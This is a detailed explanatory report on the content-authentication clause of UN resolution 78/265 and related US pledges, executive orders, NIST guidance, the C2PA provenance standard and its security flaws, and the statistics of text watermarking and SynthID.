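# Content authentication and provenance in UN General Assembly resolution 78/265

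## What paragraph 6(g) of the resolution says

Resolution 78/265 is the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States led the drafting. Mishra reported for UN News, in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, that more than 120 other states backed the text. The Assembly, which includes all 193 UN member states, adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. Most of the resolution concerns how poorer countries can get access to AI and how AI can help with development goals such as ending poverty. AI systems can also produce text, pictures, sound and video that people take for real. In subparagraph 6(g), the Assembly encourages tools that let people find out where digital content came from and whether AI had a part in it.

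Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. Content authentication means checking that content comes from its stated source and that nobody has altered it since. Both apply to ordinary photographs and to synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or significantly altered. A watermark is a signal built into the content itself, usually imperceptible, that software can detect. A label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content. Signed metadata is information attached to a file along with a digital signature, a cryptographic code that no longer matches if anyone edits the information.

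### Legal force

The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and appointments, but with few exceptions it can only make recommendations to governments. Both kinds of decision appear in the record of the meeting that adopted resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024). The Assembly also extended the term of the UN's head of security by two years, which required no further action by national governments, whereas the AI resolution does require it. A note from the American Society of International Law, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), describes the AI resolution as a set of goals and principles that creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no international body to govern AI.

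In a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, civil society groups also noted that the resolution is non-binding and has no enforcement mechanism. They still thought it worth having because governments could cite a unanimous text in later negotiations.

The Assembly's adoption of the resolution was "unanimous" only in the sense that no member objected. The president asked whether he could take it that members wished to adopt the draft, heard no objection, and declared it adopted without a vote. A government that disliked a particular line had no need to say so. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, told reporters afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", which suggests more agreement than the procedure requires.

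The list of sponsors is better evidence of support, because a country has to put its name forward. The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors. Before the adoption, a UN official read out the countries that had joined since, including China, bringing the total to 123. Neither Russia nor Mexico is on either list. Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position after the adoption, but the president ruled that the Assembly had already closed the item. Mexico sent the explanation to the Secretary-General in a letter dated the following day (Mexico, 2024).

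### The wording, clause by clause

The UN General Assembly adopted the text of draft A/78/L.49, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Subparagraph (g) is one of seventeen items, (a) to (q), that follow the opening words of paragraph 6, and much of its meaning depends on those words.

In paragraph 6 the Assembly "encourages" member states to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and lists seventeen ways to do so. Item (g) begins with the same verb: "Encouraging the development and deployment of" certain tools. So the Assembly encourages governments to encourage others to build and use the tools, and neither step is an obligation. Paragraph 6 also includes "other stakeholders" "where applicable". Elsewhere in the resolution that term covers the private sector, so a company that makes an image generator could count itself among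 those addressed. Even then, the Assembly would be encouraging it to encourage the development of such tools, but not asking it to mark its own output.

Paragraph 6(g) uses the verb "encouraging" for content authentication, as do five of the other items in paragraph 6. The resolution uses stronger verbs elsewhere. In paragraph 5 the Assembly "calls upon" states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and in paragraph 6(p) it calls on them to adopt specific measures against the gender gap in digital access.

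The opening words also set conditions. States are to act "where appropriate", in line with their own priorities and circumstances, and within their own distinct regulatory approaches. A government can therefore do almost nothing about labelling and still act consistently with 6(g). The text probably had to be this flexible for both China and the United States to sponsor it. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories complained about hedging in paragraph 6, although their concern was who gets to take part in decisions about AI.

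Under paragraph 6(g), governments should encourage "effective, accessible, adaptable, internationally interoperable technical tools, standards or practices". Because of the "or", a government could back a working practice, such as newsrooms publishing the source of every picture they run, without backing any technology. The paragraph gives no way to measure whether a tool fits the adjectives. For example, it sets no maximum error rate for a detector and no test that a watermark should pass.

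"Internationally interoperable" is the most demanding of these adjectives. It means that a system built in one country should work with systems built in others, so that a phone in Kenya can read the provenance record that a camera in Japan attached to a photograph. Content crosses borders in seconds, and a mark that only domestic software can read loses most of its value abroad. But the resolution uses the phrase routinely. It also appears in the preamble, in items (b) and (h) and in paragraph 8, where it covers testing, training and safeguards of every sort, alongside a general concern about rules fragmenting between countries. The resolution names no standard for tools to follow and gives no organisation the job of choosing one.

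The tools include "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", "such as watermarking or labelling". "Such as" makes the two techniques examples, so a government that preferred signed metadata, which 6(g) does not mention, would be following the text just as well. Signed metadata fits the phrase "provenance mechanisms" better than a label does, because a label can show that AI made a picture without showing who made it, when, or from what.

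The words "where technically feasible and appropriate" directly follow the examples of watermarking and labelling, and it is unclear whether they qualify only those examples or all the authentication mechanisms. If they qualify only the examples, a government that found watermarks unworkable for, say, short text messages would still have reason to support some other way of showing origin. The practical difference between the two readings is small, because paragraph 6 already begins with "where appropriate". Paragraph 6(g) also leaves open who decides what is feasible.

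The tools should let users "identify information manipulation", tell authentic content from content that AI generated or manipulated, and determine the origins of both. This is wider than a request to mark AI output, because information manipulation can happen without any AI, as when someone posts a real photograph of one war as a picture of another. A watermark in AI images would not help in that case, but a provenance record on the original photograph might. Covering authentic content also creates a risk, because a record of who took a picture and where can endanger the photographer. The resolution's item on privacy, (j), covers the testing of AI systems and requirements for transparency and reporting, but has no provision specific to provenance records.

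The beneficiaries are "users", another term the resolution does not define. In 6(g) it must include people who come across content online, since someone who has just generated a picture with AI already knows that it is synthetic. This implies a rough practical standard, which tools that only a forensic laboratory can operate would not meet.

The subparagraph ends with "and increasing media and information literacy", meaning people's ability to judge what they read and see. "Increasing" is grammatically parallel to "encouraging", so governments are to do this themselves, for instance in schools, rather than encourage others to do it. This makes it the most direct request in 6(g). It also fits the rest of the subparagraph, because labels are of little use to people who do not know what they mean, or who take a missing label as proof that a picture is real.

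### The rest of the resolution

No other part of the resolution deals with watermarks, labels or provenance. The closest is a clause in the preamble, where the Assembly recognises that improper or malicious use of AI could "undermine information integrity and access to information". This clause gives a reason for 6(g) but does not add to its provisions.

The preamble also limits the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain". ARTICLE 19 and the other groups objected to this limit, partly because the resolution gives no test for separating military from civilian uses when a system can serve both. For example, an advertising agency and an army's propaganda unit can use the same image generator, and the finished picture looks the same whoever ordered it. A watermark built into the generator will be in both customers' pictures, but if a government relies on each user to add a label, the resolution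 doesn't encourage it to expect one from the army.

The resolution defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems at length, but it does not define watermarking, labelling, authentication, provenance or information manipulation. It sets no deadline for action and does not require states or companies to report what they have done. Paragraph 10 mentions reporting on progress and challenges, but it addresses the UN's own agencies, within their existing mandates and resources. Paragraph 9 addresses the private sector directly and encourages it to obey applicable law and follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, but does not mention marking content.

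The security news site SC Media reported that the resolution recognised the risks of AI-generated content that may be indistinguishable from authentic content. Draft A/78/L.49 contains no such passage, and the meeting record shows that the Assembly adopted that draft without amendment as resolution 78/265. The passage may come from an earlier version that circulated during the negotiations. SC Media correctly reported that the word "deepfake" does not appear in the text.

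### Origins of the subparagraph

Thomas-Greenfield, who gave the only speech on the draft before its adoption, raised deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people, as her first specific danger. She said that more than half of the world's population would elect leaders in 2024, and that AI-generated content could "undercut the integrity of political debates" in such a year. She gave no example of this having happened, and went on to algorithmic bias and lost jobs without mentioning watermarks or labels.

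Her figure probably counts everyone living in a country with an election. In a debate on racial discrimination at the same meeting, Belgium's delegate put the number of voters at 2 billion, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

There is little evidence about how 6(g) was written. Thomas-Greenfield described months of talks with more than 120 countries and edits from many negotiators, but the record doesn't attribute any phrase to any of them. A week before the adoption, the sponsors made their case for the resolution in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), released through the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The statement covers poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education, but not content authentication. This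 suggests that 6(g) was neither controversial nor central to the sponsors' case, though public silence is weak evidence about private talks. ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories criticised the sponsors for taking the text straight to the plenary, the meeting of the full Assembly, instead of through one of its committees. A committee stage might have left more evidence of how the text was negotiated.

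The most likely source of paragraph 6(g) is US policy. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to a note by the American Society of International Law. The order also directed federal agencies to develop standards against deceptive AI content.

### Later UN texts

In July 2024, the Assembly adopted another AI resolution, which China sponsored and the United States supported, on helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the Associated Press, described the adoption of both resolutions by consensus as a sign that the two rivals were cooperating on these first international steps.

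Labelling reappeared that September in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement among UN members on digital cooperation. The Assembly had looked forward to the compact in paragraph 11 of resolution 78/265. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, reproduces paragraph 36(c) of the compact on its page *Information Integrity*. In that paragraph, governments "call on digital technology companies and developers" to keep developing solutions to the harms of AI-enabled content and to communicate publicly what they are doing. The measures they list include identifying AI-generated material, "authenticity certification for content and origins", labelling and watermarking.

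Paragraph 36(c) is firmer than 6(g). In it, governments address companies directly, use a stronger verb, and ask for public statements that journalists and researchers can later check. It also lists techniques without the reservation about technical feasibility. However, the harms it names are hate speech and discrimination, whereas 6(g) is about people being able to tell what they are looking at. Accurately labelling a hateful cartoon as AI-generated does not stop it from being hateful. Paragraph 36(c) also lacks the requirement that tools work across borders, which is arguably the most useful idea in 6(g), and companies that ignore 36(c) face no penalty.

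The cross-border question has gone mainly to standards bodies. The ITU runs a collaboration on standards for AI and multimedia authenticity, and in a 2024 report on the subject it grouped three ways of verifying provenance and authenticity: secure metadata, watermarking and fingerprinting. Fingerprinting means computing a short code from a file and storing it in a database, so that software can recognise copies later even if they carry no mark. The report also covers detection, meaning software that looks for the traces an AI model leaves in its output. The ITU calls for better ways to measure how well detectors work and for international cooperation on technical standards for them. This work is much more technical than anything in 6(g), but such standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a buyer insists on them.

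The political agreement of 2024 did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly voted to approve a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI. The United States and Paraguay, both sponsors of resolution 78/265, cast the only votes against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

A wider split followed in late November 2026 over a Russian draft in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on the UN's press release. Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is the better one to use.

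The draft supports the scientific panel and a yearly intergovernmental dialogue on AI governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it along with Russia, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ. None of the five had sponsored the American text, resolution 78/265. Like that resolution, the draft leaves out military AI. Коммерсантъ also quotes a sentence from the draft on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which matches paragraph 5 of the 2024 resolution almost word for word.

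The dispute was largely about procedure and who sets the agenda. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and would influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. According to the legal news agency РАПСИ (*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that his delegation had already removed the most contentious passages after complaints that, among other things, the draft paid too much attention to open-source technology. He blamed the opposition on states that did not want the text to prioritise developing countries.

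None of the reported objections concerned labelling or provenance, and a divided vote on a new text does not weaken the old one. But it now seems less likely that the Assembly will soon agree on anything more exact than 6(g). Japan, Norway and Switzerland, all sponsors in 2024, voted against the Russian draft. Zambia, another sponsor, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next dialogue. Mexico, which was not a sponsor in 2024, voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026. It has the same 193 members as the committee, so the committee's count is a fair guide to the result.

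## The company pledges of 2023 and Executive Order 14110

Before the General Assembly adopted paragraph 6(g) in March 2024, the United States had tried two ways of getting AI content marked. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary pledges from AI companies, and that October President Biden issued instructions to federal agencies in Executive Order 14110. Technology companies signed a separate accord on election deepfakes in February 2024.

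### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts sixteen signatories in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight commitments, the fifth of which concerns provenance.

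In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promise to "develop and deploy mechanisms that enable users to understand" whether sound, pictures or video came from AI. The mechanisms must include "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but it need not identify the user. Companies also promise to build "tools or APIs" (an API lets one program query another) to check whether an item came from their own system, and to work with standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

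The promise does not cover text. It also excludes audio and pictures that nobody would mistake for real, and content designed to be recognisable as AI-generated, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It applies only to systems that a company releases after developing its watermark. The document sets no deadline for developing one, so a company could keep releasing systems without a watermark until it was ready.

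The July version of the pledges applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which exempted existing image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model. This brought in smaller developers, whose next model might improve on their last one without leading the industry.

The companies face no penalty for breaking the promise. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called them a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

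### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, twenty companies announced at the Munich Security Conference a pledge about that year's elections, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The conference now lists 27 signatories, ten of which also signed the White House commitments. The others include TikTok, X, Snap and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Adding social platforms was useful because a hidden mark does little for voters if the platform where they see a video does not act on it.

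The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate or election official, or that mislead people about how to vote. Its definition again excludes text, and it also excludes research models and products mainly for business customers.

Signatories accepted eight commitments "through 2024". They would support methods such as watermarking and signed metadata, and work towards attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI content. The accord's examples of such methods are Google's SynthID watermark and the open standard for signed metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Platforms would seek to detect deceptive election content and to "appropriately address" it. Most of these commitments are to make an effort,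 so a company could keep them without marking much content. But signatories also promised to tell the public what they were doing, which gave outsiders something to check.

### What the companies delivered

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of them on provenance: marking audio, marking visual content, building a tool that recognises the company's own output, and working with industry and standards bodies. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

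Provenance was by far the best-kept commitment, with an average score of 92.2%, compared with 53% across all the indicators. Fourteen companies got full marks. Stability AI got 75%, losing the point for audio, and Apple got 0%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average overstates the industry's performance because half of the sixteen companies made no audio or visual models and received full scores for having no such content to mark. The other eight averaged about 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight received full scores, and all six sit on C2PA's steering committee.

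A company earned a point in this study for publishing adequate documentation. The study did not measure how much of a company's output carried a mark or how often its detection tool was right. No company appears to have replied publicly to the study.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the Munich accord in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It drew on three occasions when companies could report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and its own request in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two occasions. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific measures.

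These ratings mostly measure willingness to report. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) takes the companies' claims as true. Nearly two-thirds of its "not met" ratings went to companies that sent no report, and some of those companies may have done the promised work. The centre also found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election, so the accord's effect on elections is unknown.

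In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and called labelling a work in progress, while Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply.

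Most platforms had improved by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 items for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

These audits do not directly test either pledge. The White House commitments concern the company that generates the content and do not require any platform to display a label, and the accord's commitments had expired at the end of 2024. Still, the White House commitment was meant to let people know whether content was AI-generated, and on most of these platforms they often could not tell.

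*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that pledges without enforceable standards or independent oversight encourage symbolic compliance, in which companies signal safety but deliver little. The audits are consistent with this explanation, but they also suggest a more ordinary coordination problem.

IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models in the March audit. Meta's generator recorded the AI origin of its images in a different metadata field, which Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Some of the failures therefore occurred because companies read different marks, a problem that the words "internationally interoperable" in 6(g) address.

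The promised detection tools also took a long time to reach the public. Meta and TikTok introduced AI content detectors only around the summer of 2026, according to the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. Yet Wang and colleagues had already given Meta the point for such tools, based on evidence from 2024. Both may be right, because the 2023 text does not require companies to make the tools available to the public.

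Indicator looked for detection tools again in August 2026, when some laws already required them. Its *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of the providers it checked seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised all the test images from its own company's generator. Several of the companies in that test had never signed the 2023 commitments, so the results describe the industry more than the signatories.

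### Section 4.5 of the executive order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It defines watermarking as "embedding information, which is typically difficult to remove, into outputs created by AI" to verify the output's authenticity or its provenance, modifications or conveyance. Unlike the company pledges, the definition includes text, but it would exclude a mark that a camera builds into an ordinary photograph, because AI did not create the photograph.

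Section 4.5 sets out a sequence of tasks on synthetic content. The order gives each deadline as a number of days, and the second and third periods start only when the previous step is complete. The dates below assume that every official finished on the last permitted day.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Report on existing standards, tools and methods | Secretary of Commerce | 240 days from the order | 26 June 2024 |
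| (b) Guidance on authentication and detection | Secretary of Commerce, with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 180 days from the report | 23 December 2024 |
| (c) Instructions to agencies on labelling and authenticating official content | Director of OMB | 180 days from the guidance | 21 June 2025 |
| (d) Possible changes to federal purchasing rules | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council | None stated | None |

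The report in step (a) had to cover provenance, labelling, detection, ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent, testing software for these purposes, and auditing synthetic content. Step (c) aimed more narrowly at public confidence in the government's own material. People could check, for example, whether an evacuation notice really came from the emergency agency.

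Section 4.5 assigned tasks only to federal officials and bodies, so an AI company that ignored watermarking altogether would not have violated it. The section could have affected companies only through step (d), because new purchasing rules could have made marking a condition of selling to the government. But step (d) only required the council to "consider" an amendment.

### The order, the pledges and paragraph 6(g)

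The order and paragraph 6(g) share much of their vocabulary. In section 2(a) of the order, Biden promised "effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms" so that Americans could tell whether content came from AI. The Assembly encourages "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms" for much the same purpose. Both texts introduce watermarking with "such as", and both cover authentic as well as synthetic content.

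The pledge of July 2023 may be an even closer match. Its opening words, "develop and deploy mechanisms that enable users to", reappear in 6(g) with little change. The Assembly encourages the "development and deployment" of tools, including mechanisms, that enable users to do certain things. "Users" is a slightly odd word for the world's population, since it more naturally describes a company's customers.

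The reservation in 6(g), "where technically feasible and appropriate", closely matches the wording of the Munich accord, under which companies would attach provenance signals "where appropriate and technically feasible". The accord came out less than four weeks before the UN draft of 11 March 2024.

The United States led the drafting of the resolution, so it is reasonable to infer that its diplomats started from the White House texts, though no negotiator has confirmed this for 6(g). The link to the Munich accord is weaker because drafters commonly use such phrases.

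Section 4.5 of the order names the responsible officials and gives most of them deadlines, and the order defines its main terms. Paragraph 6(g) of the resolution does none of this, but it covers media literacy and tools that work across borders, which section 4.5 does not.

### NIST AI 100-4

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the technical work. It released a draft on 29 April 2024, according to its web page *Synthetic Content* (2023), which it updated that day. It published the final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as NIST AI 100-4, in November.

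NIST had described its draft as material for the Commerce Secretary's report, so the published document may not be identical to the report that step (a) required. But the published document's summary lists the subjects of step (a) almost word for word.

NIST sorts the available techniques into provenance tracking, which uses watermarks or metadata, and detection, which includes reading those records and looking for other signs of AI. Provenance records can help a broad audience, while NIST considers other kinds of detector better suited to analysts, such as those at a social media company. It also suggests combining techniques, because a hidden watermark is likely to survive as an image moves between platforms, and signed metadata can give fuller information if it is still attached.

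NIST concludes that no technique is a complete solution on its own, that researchers have not fully examined how well many of them work, and that most may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It also warns that provenance information can create false trust, as when someone presents a genuine picture, with a valid record, out of context.

Early critics of the order objected that it relied on techniques that were not ready, and NIST's findings largely support them on the state of the technology. The order's supporters can best respond that section 4.5 began with a survey of what existed and what still needed developing, and that no agency had to label anything until two further steps were complete. The objection is stronger against the company pledges, because firms promised "robust" mechanisms before there was an agreed definition of "robust".

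### After the revocation

When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, OMB still had five months on the timetable above to issue its instructions on official content. The schedule may have been even later. If the 180 days for step (b) ran from NIST's approval of its report on 18 November 2024, the Commerce Department's guidance was not due until 17 May 2025. Agencies were therefore not yet due to receive any instructions when the revocation removed the duty to complete the remaining steps.

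NIST's report stayed in place after the order ended. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes the report, along with later agency guidance, as the operative federal reference, and says it sets explicit "requirements" for keeping metadata intact when platforms re-encode files. That overstates the report's force, since NIST calls it an overview of technical approaches. *Watermarking Without Standards* calls watermarking's place in federal policy ambiguous, given the new administration's focus on competitiveness.

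The revocation did not cancel the company pledges, so they also survived, at least on paper. For the article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories shortly before Trump took office whether they would keep their promises. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that their commitments stood. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about innovation or working with government.

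Some members of Congress want a binding rule, at least for elections. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed that simulated or altered video and audio of candidates carry either an "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol like the copyright sign with the letters "AI", according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). The label would be visible to voters, which neither the 2023 pledge nor section 4.5 required of AI companies, but the rule would cover only synthetic content about candidates.

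## C2PA and watermarking: how they work and how well

The White House commitments and Executive Order 14110 called for provenance marks but left the choice of technique open. The large AI companies have since relied mainly on signed metadata that follows the C2PA standard and on invisible watermarks.

### Who runs C2PA

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a photo-verification company, founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in February 2021. The founders wanted one standard in place of two efforts (C2PA, 2021). Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative was building a tool for creators to claim authorship, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, was attaching signals to news items to show that nobody had tampered with them. The coalition released the first full version of its standard in January 2022 and uses the name Content Credentials for records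 that follow it.

A steering committee governs the coalition. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the committee in 2024, according to C2PA's news archive. Its other members that September were Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Publicis, Sony and Truepic (C2PA, 2024). TikTok, previously an ordinary member of the coalition, joined the committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Several of the companies that write the standard also make AI image generators, and several control whether users of their platforms see a credential.

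### How a Content Credential works

A Content Credential is a bundle of signed statements about a file. The standard defines 20 types of statement and lets companies add their own, according to a white paper from C2PA (2025). Two types are compulsory. One lists what someone did to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other ties the credential to the file with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so a checking tool can recompute it and compare the result with the original.

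The camera or program then signs the whole bundle with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Since anybody can generate a pair of keys, C2PA keeps a list of the organisations it trusts to issue certificates to signers. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if the signature is intact and nobody has tampered with the file, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also comes from an organisation on the list.

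A credential can also include the credentials of earlier versions, which C2PA calls ingredients. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records that it created the picture, computes the hash and signs. The photographer then uses an AI tool in an editing program to remove a parked car. The program checks the camera's credential and notes the result, records that an AI system made the edit, computes a new hash and signs again.

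Anyone who opens the edited file can see both steps. They can verify the second hash but usually not the first, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. C2PA acknowledges in an explainer that they have to rely instead on the program's record that the original passed its check.

The photographer then uploads the picture to a social network, which shrinks it and saves the smaller copy without the credential, so the record that the car was edited out is lost. A checking tool now reports that it found no Content Credentials, as it would for a picture that never had any.

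An intact credential shows only who signed which statements about which file. A photographer could stage a flood with a fire hose, and the camera would still sign the picture. The signer is normally a device or program, and the core standard does not cover the identity of the person using it. A signature also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, as the review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out.

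### False attribution and other failures

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard, as well as real products and the checking tools. They found that the underlying cryptography was sound but the rules for using it were not.

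In one clear case of false attribution, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image as though the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, so a tool can pass C2PA's conformance programme and still accept a forgery of this kind.

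Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without the tools detecting the change. Conversely, an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA's white paper had already described how to prevent failures from expiry by adding a timestamp from a trusted authority while the certificate is still valid, but a signer can leave it out.

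Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right when someone has a strong motive to forge. Their findings matter less to someone who just wants to know whether a holiday picture came from ChatGPT. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

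### A watermark in text

Signed metadata is attached to a file, so it doesn't carry over when someone copies a paragraph out of a chatbot. A text watermark therefore has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at most steps it has several good candidates. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) explains that the watermark influences the choice among them without adding anything to the text.

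In a simple watermarking scheme, a secret key determines which share γ of the possible words is favoured at each step, and the model is made more likely to choose those words. A reader will not notice that the model wrote "large" where it might have written "big", but someone with the key can count the favoured words.

Say a passage has T words, of which G are favoured. A writer who knows nothing of the key will land on favoured words at the rate γ, so the expected number is γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector computes how many standard deviations the real count lies above the expected one:

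z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked passages would reach that count by chance.

A 20-word reply with 14 favoured words has the same 70% share, but its z is only 4/2.24, or about 1.8. About one in 17 unmarked replies of that length would have 14 or more favoured words. For a fixed share of favoured words, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four times as long to double z.

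A longer text does not make the watermark easier to detect if the model has little choice of words. In a 200-word list of dates and names, perhaps 160 words have only one correct option, and about 80 of those will be favoured by chance. If the model picks favoured words 70% of the time in the other 40 places, that adds 28, for a total of 108 and a z-score of about 1.1. The developer could make the model favour those words more strongly, but it would then start getting dates wrong.

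This gives "where technically feasible" in paragraph 6(g) a fairly definite meaning for text. A watermark can be detected in a long essay but often not in a one-line answer. OpenAI gives the same reasons on its help page and lists computer code as another hard case. The European Union's code of practice on marking therefore does not require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs under 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

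OpenAI's system, textGrain, is subtler than the scheme above. It makes several adjusted versions of the model's word probabilities, which average out to the original ones, and the key determines which version the model uses at each step. OpenAI tested it with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, using a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. The detector caught between 42.2% of marked passages, in Romanian, and 69.0%, in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in languages where the detector caught less than 60%.

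Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports another set of OpenAI's figures. The detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. The help page does not give the length of its test passages, so the two sets are hard to compare. The drop is much steeper than the simple scheme would suggest. Replacing 50 of the 200 words at random would lower the expected count from 140 to 130, which still gives a z of 4.2. Real marks are probably weaker than the one in the example. Many schemes also use the preceding words to determine which words the key favours, so changing one word can distort the count for the next few.

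With a 1% error rate, a teacher who ran 300 honest essays through such a detector would expect to accuse three students wrongly. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI itself calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

### SynthID

The most widely used watermark for pictures and sound is probably SynthID, from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. It hides a signal in the pixels of an image or the waveform of a recording. DeepMind launched it in August 2023 for a limited group of cloud customers generating images, and extended it to text and video in May 2024, according to PPC Land. Google had marked over 10 billion items by 2025, according to its announcement *SynthID Detector*. A year later it reported marking more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search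 & Chrome*). These totals do not measure how many of the marks survive.

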